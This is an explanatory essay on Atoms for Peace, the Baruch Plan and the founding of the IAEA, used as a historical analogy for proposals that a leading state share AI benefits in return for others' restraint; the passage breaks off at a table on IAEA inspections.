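# Atoms for Peace and AI benefit sharing: offering others the gains of a technology instead of limiting oneself

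## What does it mean to share benefits instead of limiting oneself?

Atoms for Peace was a policy that President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States offered other countries help with civilian uses of nuclear energy, on the understanding that they would not use the help to make weapons, while its own weapons programme kept growing. More recently, several writers on AI governance have proposed a similar arrangement, in which the state with the most capable AI systems would share the gains from them, and other states would agree not to build such systems themselves, or to build them only under common rules.

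Atoms for Peace and AI benefit sharing are both trades between unequal parties. One state, the leader, is ahead in a technology that has great civilian value but can also do great harm. Another state, the laggard, is behind but could still try to catch up. The leader gives money, services or equipment in return for forbearance, meaning the laggard's promise not to develop the dangerous technology. The leader keeps that technology and remains free to improve it, unlike in ordinary arms control, where each side gives up some of the same thing.

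### Three courses open to a leader

A state that leads in a technology and worries about what others will do once they catch up has roughly three options. It can restrain itself by limiting its own programme and ask others to do the same. It can deny others the technology through secrecy and export bans. Or it can share the harmless part of the technology and ask others to forgo the harmful part in return.

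A leader that restrains itself gives up some or all of its lead, and restraint is only safe if the leader can check that others are holding back too. Denial doesn't need the laggard's consent, but it often needs the consent of third parties. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the United States had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea when it restricted exports of AI chips to China. Denial also works only for a time. In March 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, five consultants to the State Department expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, which *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) called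 the general view. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Sharing benefits assumes that the leader can separate a harmless part of the technology from the rest, and that the laggard wants that part enough to give up the rest.

In practice, leaders mix these courses, and sharing depends partly on denial. If a lagging state can buy the benefits on the open market or produce them at home, the leader's offer is worth little. Dennis and colleagues list this among the main difficulties with benefit sharing, which may be redundant if market forces spread AI's gains anyway. So a leader who wants other states to hold back in exchange for a benefit must be able to withhold it from those that refuse.

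### Reactor fuel and bomb material

Whether a harmless part exists is a technical question. For nuclear energy the answer is "partly", and the reasons matter for everything that followed.

Uranium is the only natural material in any abundance that can sustain a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release energy and neutrons that split more atoms. About 0.7 percent of mined uranium is U-235, the isotope that can sustain the reaction, and nearly all the rest is U-238, which cannot. Enrichment means raising the share of U-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while bomb designers prefer around 90 percent. By convention, uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

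The same kind of plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons. Worse, a plant that makes fuel with 5 percent U-235 has already done well over half the work of reaching 90 percent, because it has removed the great majority of the original U-238.

Plutonium is a second route to a bomb. When a U-238 nucleus inside a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns over several days into plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb just as U-235 can. Ordinary reactor fuel is mostly U-238, so used fuel contains plutonium whatever the owner intends. Chemists can dissolve the fuel and separate out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing.

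A research reactor is much smaller, and scientists use it as a source of neutrons for experiments and to make radioactive materials for medicine. At low power it makes too little plutonium to matter for weapons. But the people who run it learn to calculate and control a chain reaction, to handle and shield radioactive material, and often to separate radioactive elements chemically. A weapons programme needs people with those skills. Some research reactors also run on highly enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker could use with little or no further enrichment.

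Barnard and colleagues made an early and careful attempt to sort these activities into dangerous and safe ones, though they conceded that peaceful and military work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or U-235 of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-making reactors and research on explosives were therefore dangerous. They considered radioactive tracers and small research reactors safe. They also considered power reactors safe, with some supervision, if they burned "denatured" fuel, meaning bomb material mixed with something that spoils it for explosives. They estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years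 to make a few weapons.

This line has two weaknesses. First, the safe side depended on the dangerous side for its fuel. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about another kilowatt of capacity in dangerous plants. The second weakness is denaturing, which drew doubts at once. Within twelve days of publication, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had called its leading scientists together to judge how much safety denaturing gave, according to the Department of State's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these early proposals, say flatly that denaturing is not technically possible. That is about right for plutonium but seems too strong for uranium, since diluting U-235 with U-238 works until somebody enriches the mixture again.

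The sorting rule was also based on material and equipment. A small research reactor passed because it could not produce enough of any material for a bomb, and the rule did not account for what the reactor's staff might learn.

### Using an AI model and building one

With AI, the natural dividing line is between using a system and being able to make one. A developer builds a model by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. The chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute to run them can use the model without asking the developer, and can also modify it, including by training away its safeguards.

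A developer can also keep the weights and sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests over a network and receive answers. The provider can monitor, filter, slow or cut off this traffic, and it can refuse to serve whole countries. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld their models from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Syria in January 2025.

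Building an advanced AI model is much harder than using one. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $78 million, while a subscription to the company's ChatGPT cost $20 a month at the start of 2025. A group that knows exactly how to train an advanced model still needs the chips, data and engineers to do it. Barnard and colleagues similarly attributed the American atomic monopoly in 1946 partly to knowledge and partly to physical plants, and thought that the knowledge was easier to pass on.

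An API customer is a bit like a country that buys electricity from a neighbour's reactor. It gets the power but never handles the fuel. A country that receives the weights is closer to one that receives the reactor, except that weights cost almost nothing to copy and nobody can reliably take them back. The electricity comparison makes API access look somewhat safer than it is, because a customer can use some of what it receives to build models of its own. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and producing good text of this kind requires access to a powerful model.

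### What a leader can share, and when sharing shifts power

Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean any effort to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social gains. They distinguish three forms.

- Sharing resources means passing on the inputs for building and running AI: compute, data, trained people, and information about training methods. One version is a common pool of computing power, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund together. Another is subsidised time on a cloud provider's chips.
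- Sharing access means letting others use finished systems, through applications, an API or published weights. Governments could subsidise this, or companies could charge less in poorer countries.
- Sharing financial proceeds means handing over part of the money, whether from company profits or from tax revenue, as direct payments or through a global fund.

The three forms of sharing (resources, access and money) were meant at least as much for development aid as for bargains between rivals, and they look different when the leader wants the recipient to refrain from building advanced AI in return. Resources help the recipient build it. Cloud compute is less risky than chips, because the provider can cut it off but can't take back chips that have been shipped abroad. Access lets the recipient use AI without being able to build it, provided the model weights stay in the leader's country. The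 recipient can spend money on chips, so even money, which looks the most harmless of the three, can help it build.

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), an essay on what the United States might offer other governments, draws a distinction that fits the bargaining case better. It defines benefit sharing as sharing that does not significantly alter the balance of power between giver and recipient, and power sharing as sharing that does. Monitored API access to an American model is benefit sharing, since the United States could end it at any time. Providing a copy of the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is power sharing. So is granting a veto over how the leader develops or deploys its systems, even though this transfers no technology.

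Justen calls the distinction fuzzy, and he is right, because a payment that is large enough and impossible to take back also shifts the balance. The distinction also doesn't match the GovAI categories, which count both API access and published weights as "sharing access", while Justen's distinction separates the two for a frontier model.

Much of the difference depends on whether the leader can take back what it gives. Justen notes in passing that the easier a benefit is to revoke, the safer it is for the leader to give, but the more the recipient has to rely on the leader's word.

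### The plan that would have bound the leader too

In 1946, seven years before Atoms for Peace, the United States proposed a plan that combined power sharing with self-restraint. Its first version was a study by Barnard and colleagues, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

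The consultants considered and rejected the obvious scheme, in which states promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they comply. If every state could enrich uranium and make plutonium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge intentions, and rivals would suspect each other whatever the inspectors found. A single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would also need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters.

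Their alternative was to take the dangerous activities away from states altogether. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. States and companies could do the safe work under licence. This would make cheating much easier to recognise, because any uranium mine or plutonium reactor outside the Authority's hands would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs.

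Once the plan was in full operation, no country would own atomic weapons, the material for them or the plants to make it. The United States, the only country that had all three, would have given up the most, but it would have done so late. In their covering letter to the report, Acheson's committee stressed that the United States would have to stop making bombs only "at some stage", not necessarily when the plan was proposed or even when the Authority began work. Its existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, and if the plan collapsed, the United States would still be ahead. The State Department published all this, so Soviet officials could read it.

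Bernard Baruch, the financier whom the government chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it harder to accept. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he offered to stop manufacturing bombs, dispose of the existing ones and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy, but only after a system of control was working and punishments were in place. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to shield a violator. He also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of events a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Soviet Union would have to reveal secret information about its resources at the start, while the United States gave up little and could still walk away.

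Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would set its own legal penalties for violations. The United States would therefore have to disarm before any tested system of control existed. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

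The evidence doesn't really support the idea that a fairer sequence would have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined" because the two governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 American officials had lost whatever hope they had and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet side was doing much the same. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

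Still, the dispute over who would move first was real, and neither government resolved it. Both kept working on bombs throughout the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, and Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. Eisenhower's 1953 offer avoided the dispute by letting governments keep their bombs and the plants that made them.

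## What did Eisenhower offer in 1953, and what did the United States keep?

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, a few days before Eisenhower won the presidency. According to the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace*, the blast had the force of 10 million tons of TNT and destroyed the test island. The larger of the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 had a force of 23,000 tons. The *Official History of the USAEC* describes how Eisenhower read the news before he took office, in a top secret memorandum that the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission sent at President Truman's request. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953.

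Eisenhower wanted to speak publicly about all this, at first mainly about the danger. In an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of the speech, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich describes how the emphasis changed over several months of drafting. The proposal for an agency appeared late in that process and was Eisenhower's own initiative.

### The proposal in the speech

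Much of Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), given to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, is about bombs. He told the delegates that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its stockpile was growing daily. The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs near the end.

Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material "from their stockpiles" to a new agency under the United Nations, and keep contributing over time. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency would store and guard the material in what he called a bank, and work out how to allot it to peaceful uses such as farming and medicine. He gave special weight to providing electricity to parts of the world that had too little.

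Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute as far as "elementary prudence" allowed, and he expected the first contributions to be small. He gave no quantities and left the ratio of contributions between countries to private talks.

Eisenhower presented the plan's modesty as an advantage, because it could start without a worldwide system of inspection. He had a point, since the Baruch Plan had run into trouble partly over who would have to reveal what, and when. An agency that receives a shipment of nuclear material only has to weigh and test it, and doesn't need to know where the donor's bomb plants are or how much material the donor still has. But for the same reason, nobody could tell from the agency's records whether the donors' military stocks were shrinking.

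Eisenhower said he would submit to Congress any plan that met four aims. The plan had to encourage research into peaceful uses, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles, show people everywhere that the great powers put human aspirations ahead of armaments, and open a new channel for talks on the harder problems.

Of these aims, only the reduction of stockpiles would have affected the weapons themselves, and the proposal did not guarantee it. Eisenhower did not offer to cap the number of American bombs, slow the production of fissile material, stop testing, renounce the use of atomic weapons or let inspectors into military plants. Some of the contributions would be natural uranium, and giving that away would not shrink any existing arsenal.

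Eisenhower also asked very little of the countries that would receive the material. The agency would allot it to peaceful purposes, but he did not ask the recipients to promise never to build weapons. He described a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both already had the bomb, and said everyone else stood to benefit. The exchange of civilian help for restraint on weapons took shape only later, when the United States and the new agency attached conditions to their help.

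### How a gift could widen the American lead

Eisenhower told the Assembly that the United States had "a great quantitative advantage" in atomic weapons. A state that has much more than its rival can give away as much as the rival does, or several times as much, and still increase its relative lead.

In an example with invented figures, the leader has 1,000 kilograms of bomb material and the laggard has 200, so the leader has five times as much.

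| Leader gives (kg) | Laggard gives (kg) | Leader keeps (kg) | Laggard keeps (kg) | Ratio | Gap (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 | 800 |
| 50 | 50 | 950 | 150 | 6.3 | 800 |
| 150 | 50 | 850 | 150 | 5.7 | 700 |
| 250 | 50 | 750 | 150 | 5.0 | 600 |
| 300 | 50 | 700 | 150 | 4.7 | 550 |

When both give 50 kilograms, the laggard loses a quarter of its stock and the leader loses a twentieth. The leader can give three times as much as the laggard and still increase its relative lead. If it gives five times as much, its relative lead stays the same, because it started with five times as much. In general, if the leader has A and gives a, while the laggard has B and gives b, the leader's relative lead grows whenever a/b is smaller than A/B.

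A better ratio isn't necessarily worth much, though. The leader never gains in kilograms, because the gap stays at 800 if the gifts are equal and shrinks if the leader gives more. Eisenhower said in the speech that even a vast superiority in numbers could not prevent a surprise attack, for which an aggressor needs only some minimum number of bombs. If that minimum takes 180 kilograms, giving up 50 would put the laggard below it, which would help the leader far more than a rise in the ratio from 5.0 to 6.3. But a laggard that makes 100 kilograms a year would be back above the minimum in about four months.

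Production matters more than any single gift. Suppose the leader makes 300 kilograms a year and the laggard makes 100. After five years without gifts, they have 2,500 and 700 kilograms, and the leader's advantage has shrunk from 5 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1. If each gives away 50 kilograms every year, they end with 2,250 and 450, and the leader still has five times as much. Regular equal gifts would therefore preserve a lead that would otherwise shrink. Neither side would be disarming, since each would still have more than twice the material it started with.

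The leader also has to know roughly how much the laggard has. If the laggard secretly has 500 kilograms, the leader's advantage is only 2 to 1, and giving 150 kilograms while the laggard gives 50 would cut it to 1.9 to 1. Equal gifts are safer because they increase the advantage of whoever has the larger stock, whatever the exact figures are.

In September 1953 Eisenhower asked Lewis Strauss, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, about an agreement to place fissile material under the United Nations for peaceful use. Strauss (1953), in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, replied that the idea deserved further study but was impractical for the time being, because the United States knew too little about Soviet stockpiles and production. Eisenhower gave the speech anyway, less than three months later. Starting with small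 contributions and leaving their ratio open was a reasonable way to handle that uncertainty, since misjudging the Soviet stockpile would then do little harm.

### Twenty times as many weapons

The American arsenal grew about twentyfold while Eisenhower was president, from January 1953 to January 1961. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 841 weapons for 1952 and 18,638 for 1960. These are year-end counts, since each total equals the previous year's total plus the weapons built and minus the weapons retired during the year. If the department used calendar years, these are the best figures for when he took office and when he left. If it used fiscal years, the true numbers lie between these and the next year's totals, which are 1,169 for 1953 and 22,229 for 1961. A common summary, that the arsenal grew from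 just over 1,000 weapons to around 22,000, matches those later totals.

The stockpile's explosive power grew much faster. The same list puts the total at about 50 megatons in 1952 and about 20,500 in 1960, roughly 400 times as much. The average weapon went from about 59 kilotons to 1.1 megatons as hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile. The total was 73 megatons in 1953, then rose to 339 in 1954 and 2,880 in 1955 while diplomats discussed the atomic pool.

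To meet the aim of reducing stockpiles, the United States would have had to give away far more material than the small contributions Eisenhower had in mind. In 1954, the first full year after the speech, it added 534 weapons to its total, net of retirements. Just to keep that total from growing, it would have had to give away the material for more than 500 bombs that year. The stockpile kept growing after Eisenhower left office and peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to NNSA, the federal agency that now looks after it.

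All of this was deliberate. The administration's military policy, called the New Look, relied more on nuclear weapons so that the country could spend less on other forces. An official history released by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986) describes it as emphasizing retaliatory striking power, mostly atomic, at the expense of balanced conventional forces. In *Diary Entry by the President's Press Secretary*, Hagerty similarly explained that cutting military manpower allowed "more emphasis on nuclear weapons, guided missiles and the Air Force".

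In *Remarks Prepared by Lewis L. Strauss*, from April 1954, Strauss told an audience in Los Angeles that the failure of the Baruch proposals had left the United States no alternative but to press forward with the build-up. In June 1955 Eisenhower accepted an interagency group's advice that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests would not serve American interests unless it was part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards.

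The United States offered the pool a small share of one input to its weapons and went on building more of them, so the pool was not a measure of restraint. Defenders of the policy could fairly argue that the United States could hardly stop building weapons on its own while a rival was also arming.

### The Soviet reply

The Soviet government first replied on 21 December 1953. It was willing to talk, but it wanted an agreement to prohibit atomic weapons and an early promise from governments not to use them.

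Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, put this into a formal draft when he met John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, in Berlin on 30 January 1954. Dulles cabled the text home in *The Secretary of State to the Department of State*. Under the draft, the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Communist China would accept an "unconditional obligation" not to use atomic, hydrogen or other weapons of mass destruction, and would call on other countries to join them. The draft described this as a step towards removing such weapons from national arsenals under strict international control.

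On 19 March, the United States sent a memorandum with more details of the proposed agency. The Soviet government rejected the plan in a confidential note on 27 April, and *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, attacked it publicly a month later. The CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954) includes a translation of what appears to be the April note, whose argument goes well beyond propaganda.

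The note first argued that if states gave the agency a small part of their atomic material, most of the material would still go into bombs. Production was rising so quickly each year that the contributions would not reduce the number of new weapons, and might only "create the appearance" of a reduction. The American figures for 1954 and 1955 support this.

The note then warned that an operator of power reactors could generate electricity on an industrial scale while turning harmless material into explosive material, increasing the total amount of bomb material. Without limits on such production, by states or by the agency itself, the peaceful use of atomic energy would add to the stocks available for weapons.

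This was somewhat overstated as a description of reactors in general, since only a breeder reactor makes more fissile material than it burns. An ordinary power reactor makes less, but it makes plutonium, which was enough for the argument. Soviet officials had practical reasons to understand this. Morokhov, in *The First Atomic Power Station and International Co-operation*, dates the start of the first Soviet atomic power station to 27 June 1954, only two months after the note.

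The last objection was that the American plan would not reduce the danger of atomic war, because it did not restrict when or why a state could use its bombs. The Soviet government wanted the weapon banned outright, with international control over the ban.

Molotov's draft had a weakness similar to the one he saw in Eisenhower's plan. A promise not to use atomic weapons would leave every bomb and bomb plant in place, and inspectors could not verify whether a country intended to keep it. In September 1953, the Soviet Union had again called for an unconditional ban at the United Nations without specifying the controls. The 1946 dispute over whether the ban or the controls should come first was still unresolved.

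The draft also suited Soviet strengths, much as the pool suited American ones. In a 1953 policy paper, the National Security Council expected the Soviet bloc to keep large conventional forces capable of aggression. The New Look countered those forces with the threat of atomic retaliation. If both sides had honoured a promise never to use the bomb, the United States would have lost the basis of its strategy, while the Soviet Union would still have had its army. CIA analysts thought Moscow wanted to make it politically hard for Washington to use nuclear weapons except in retaliation.

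So each government was asking for a concession that would hurt the other more than itself. That alone did not make either proposal dishonest, but it explains why sensible technical objections from Moscow got little hearing. The CIA memorandum deals mainly with the timing of the *Pravda* article and its likely effect on opinion, and does not examine whether the warning about power reactors was true.

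The Soviet Union dropped its rejection, and by July 1955 it had said it was ready to join negotiations for the agency. It had also begun to share its knowledge of peaceful uses with other countries. *The Soviet Union and the Atom* (Jonas, 1958) traces this programme from 1954 to 1958.

### What Eisenhower was trying to do

Historians disagree about whether the offer was meant as a first step towards disarmament or as a move in the Cold War contest for world opinion. It can also be read as reassurance for allies, or as cover for the growth of the arsenal. These readings may all be partly true, since a president can have several reasons for a speech and his officials can have others.

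The case that Eisenhower sincerely sought disarmament rests partly on what he said in private. At a National Security Council meeting, where he had no public to impress, he said he could see no final answer to the nuclear problem if both sides simply went on building bigger and better weapons, and that it was a matter of despair to look ahead to such a future. The small scale of the pool is also consistent with sincerity. A plan that demanded a world authority had already failed, so it was sensible to look for something that two hostile governments could do without trusting each other, in the hope that they would come to cooperate more.

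But the speech did not say what should follow this first step. Three weeks later Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, wrote in *Atomic Control Plan* (1953) that full control must cover the production of atomic material, its storage, and its use for both military and peaceful purposes. Controlling production alone would require dealing with the risk of secret plants. Eisenhower's pool covered only the storage and civilian use of whatever material governments chose to give.

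Eisenhower later proposed a more serious measure. Burr (2010), who edited a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, identifies him as the first president to propose a worldwide end to the production of fissile material for weapons. Such a cutoff would have bound the United States as well, and it would have met much of the Soviet objection about quantities. The proposal counts in favour of his sincerity, and it also shows how little the 1953 offer required of the United States by comparison.

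There is also good evidence for the Cold War campaign. The Eisenhower Library's list of documents behind the speech includes several about Operation Candor, a plan to speak frankly to the American public about the atomic danger, and many papers from the files of C. D. Jackson, the presidential adviser who worked on the speech. In a memorandum to Jackson on 31 December 1953, which the Eisenhower Foundation titles *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*, the president supported starting immediately on Jackson's recommendations for carrying out the proposal. The press noticed the speech's firmness as well as its generosity. TIME's *The Nation* told readers that an enemy would struggle to find "a sign of weakness" in it.

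The offer worked well as a campaign because it was awkward to refuse. Accepting meant the Soviet Union would give up material from a smaller stock, but refusing would make it look as if it were keeping cheap electricity from poor countries. CIA analysts thought *Pravda*'s tone suggested a fear that rejection would be a propaganda loss. They also noticed that *Pravda* seemed sensitive to Eisenhower's suggestion that he might go ahead "without waiting for anyone", and that it accused the United States of preparing an international atomic energy cartel.

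Allies had their own reasons to want a change in American atomic policy. According to a summary by the Eisenhower Foundation (1953), Winston Churchill pressed Eisenhower at Bermuda on 5 December, three days before the speech, to restore the close atomic cooperation of the war years. Eisenhower sympathised but explained that American law limited what he could share. Documents in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* show that two days before that meeting the National Security Council had adopted a policy on giving atomic information to allies, partly out of concern for the supply of uranium ore. Dulles also had ore in mind at Berlin, where he told Molotov that countries with sources of raw material, such as Belgium, had an interest in the talks. The alliance is therefore a plausible motive for sharing atomic technology in general,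 but it explains less well why Eisenhower chose a pool that had to include the Soviet Union.

The best support for reading the offer as cover for the build-up comes from a later paper. *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955) is a draft for the Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated how agencies carried out security policy. It recommends that officials find ways to increase the impact of news about peaceful uses "in order to reduce attention to nuclear weapons", for example by timing the peaceful announcements before and after other announcements. This is unusually plain evidence that officials used the programme to distract people.

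The draft is weaker evidence about why Eisenhower made the offer, because it dates from more than a year after the speech. Eisenhower also spoke openly about the arsenal in the speech, saying how many tests the United States had carried out and that all four of its armed services could use atomic weapons. "Cover" is therefore too strong a word for the speech, though it fits some of the publicity that followed.

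The historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin argues that the idea was older than Eisenhower's presidency, which makes Eisenhower's personal intentions less decisive. There is some support for this in the Truman administration's files. In September 1952 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, drafted a memorandum about how to announce the coming hydrogen bomb test. Murray (1952), in *Memorandum for the National Security Council*, called it indispensable to accompany news of a success with renewed assurances of America's peaceful intentions. At least one senior official had therefore already thought of pairing a more powerful weapon with a message of peace, but the draft does not show that anyone had yet proposed a pool of fissile material. The most obvious source for international ownership of such material is the 1946 plan, though Eisenhower kept only the plan's agency and not its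 monopoly.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that Eisenhower acted out of both real hope and Cold War calculation. He seems to have wanted a way out of the arms race, and he chose a first step that would leave the United States no worse off if nothing came of it.

Eisenhower's administration was aware of the risk of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, though it has also been accused of ignoring it. Eisenhower warned in the speech that the knowledge several nations had would "eventually be shared by others, possibly all others". If secrecy was going to fail anyway, it made some sense to share peaceful uses early and to keep the material in an agency's bank, where he promised special protection against seizure. The risk also came up in the National Security Council, where Strauss said it would be quite a long time before "little countries" could manufacture nuclear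 weapons.

The defence answers a charge of ignorance but not one of misjudgement. Strauss was talking about when small countries would be able to make bombs, which depended partly on how much help they got. A country that had to train its own physicists and build its own reactor would need longer than one that received training and a reactor from abroad. From April 1954 the administration also had the written Soviet warning that reactors built for electricity would produce material for bombs.

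## How did the offer become the IAEA, and whom did its rules bind?

When Eisenhower made his offer, American law did not allow him to carry it out. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, kept most nuclear technology secret and in government hands. In 1954 Congress replaced it with a new Atomic Energy Act, which, according to an anniversary article in Nuclear Engineering International, opened the field to private companies, foreign partners and international trade. The 1954 act let the government help other countries through agreements with one country at a time or by joining an "international atomic pool" of the kind Eisenhower had described. The pool didn't exist yet, so the government started with the agreements.

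### What a Section 123 agreement contained

Section 123 of the Act sets the terms for cooperation with another country. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations for the agency, explain the procedure in *Atoms for Peace: The New International Atomic Energy Agency*.

1. The Atomic Energy Commission negotiates a text with the other government that fixes what the United States will supply, how much, and on what terms.
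2. The other government guarantees that it will not put the material to military use or pass it on to anyone else, except as the agreement allows.
3. The President must determine in writing that the agreement will promote American defence and security and pose no unreasonable risk to them.
4. The text then lies before a committee of Congress for thirty days, after which it can take effect without a vote.

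By October 1956 the United States had negotiated 41 such agreements with 39 countries, 34 for research reactors and seven for power reactors. The government usually leased the fuel for research reactors and sold it for power reactors, and it generally promised to keep supplying material for at least five years. It also paid for the plutonium that American plants recovered from the used fuel. This made the fuel cheaper and gave recipients a reason to give up the by-product that mattered most for weapons.

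In return, the recipient promised to use American help only for peaceful purposes and admitted American inspectors, who had about the same rights of access that the new agency's inspectors would later have. The promise covered only what the United States supplied, so a country could have built a bomb using its own uranium and its own reactor without breaking it.

If a recipient broke the agreement, the United States could demand that it correct the violation, and then stop the supply and ask for the material back. Getting misused material back would depend on the recipient's cooperation, as Bechhoefer and Stein say of the agency's similar right. The threat to stop deliveries was more serious, but only for reactors that needed enriched uranium, which hardly anyone outside the United States and the Soviet Union could supply. A reactor that ran on natural uranium could get fuel elsewhere.

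The Soviet Union competed for the same customers. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, counts American agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959 and Soviet agreements with 26 by 1968. The Soviet Union asked recipients only to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel, without inspections. Because the plutonium went back with the fuel, the lack of inspections was less careless than it sounds.

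### From a bank to a clearing house, and partly back

Eisenhower's bank made sense only if the Soviet Union also contributed, and in the spring of 1954 it refused. Its warning about power reactors embarrassed the State Department. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic matters, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how the Americans meant to stop the spread, Smith and his colleagues could only answer that "ways could be found".

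In a note he handed Molotov on 1 May 1954, Dulles said the agency was not meant to control atomic weapons. From then on American officials negotiated mainly over civilian help and the checks that would go with it, though they did not entirely drop Eisenhower's aim of smaller stockpiles. At the founding conference in 1956, Strauss still spoke of diverting material from arsenals.

In November 1954 the American ambassador to the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, told the General Assembly that the agency might do better as a clearing house. It would then match countries that wanted material with countries that had it, without taking custody of the material as a bank would. The Assembly endorsed the agency unanimously the next month.

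Britain wrote the first draft of a statute in December 1954, and the United States responded with its own. Eight countries then worked on the text: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last five were included because of their uranium mines. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to take part, and the Americans partly returned to the idea of a bank. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the group, and between February and April 1956 the twelve countries produced a text close to the final one.

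While preparing for these talks, American officials faced the problem Molotov had raised, that spreading nuclear technology would make it harder to control. Nobody knew whether inspection would work. Some scientists suggested mixing a source of gamma rays into nuclear material so that inspectors could track it. Estimates of how many inspectors a single plant would need were very high. John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should withdraw the offer. He decided against it, because Eisenhower would lose face and other suppliers who worried less about weapons would take over. Hall was probably right about other suppliers in the case of research reactors, which several countries could build. That argument was weaker for enriched uranium, where the United States had only one serious competitor.

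A conference of 82 states opened in New York on 20 September 1956. Delegates needed a two-thirds majority to amend the draft Statute, which favoured the twelve countries that had written it. They approved the Statute on 23 October, and 70 states signed it three days later. It came into force on 29 July 1957. France and Canada deposited their ratifications that day, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (1957).

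The Soviet Union's position had changed considerably since the spring of 1954. That September it agreed to discuss peaceful uses separately from disarmament. In October 1955 it accepted that inspectors could visit plants in countries that received help, and a year later it supported the Statute, including its provisions for inspections. In return, the agency would notify the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, of any question that touched on peace and security, and the World Court would not have compulsory jurisdiction over disputes.

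### What Articles II, III and XII cover

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the Agency two tasks. It must try to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity", and it must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to further a military purpose. The second task covers only assistance that the Agency provides, requests or supervises. Article II does not require the Agency to stop states from making bombs without that assistance.

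Article III allows the Agency to apply safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection to detect diversion to weapons, in three cases. It may apply them to whatever it supplies or arranges, to a deal between other states if those states ask, and to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks.

Article XII sets out what the Agency may do once one of these conditions holds. It may examine the design of a reactor, require records and reports, and approve the method of reprocessing used fuel. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone who works with the material or equipment. These powers were unprecedented, as Bechhoefer and Stein note, but they apply only where the Statute requires safeguards, and only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement".

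| What the state does | Does the Agency inspect it? |
|---|---|
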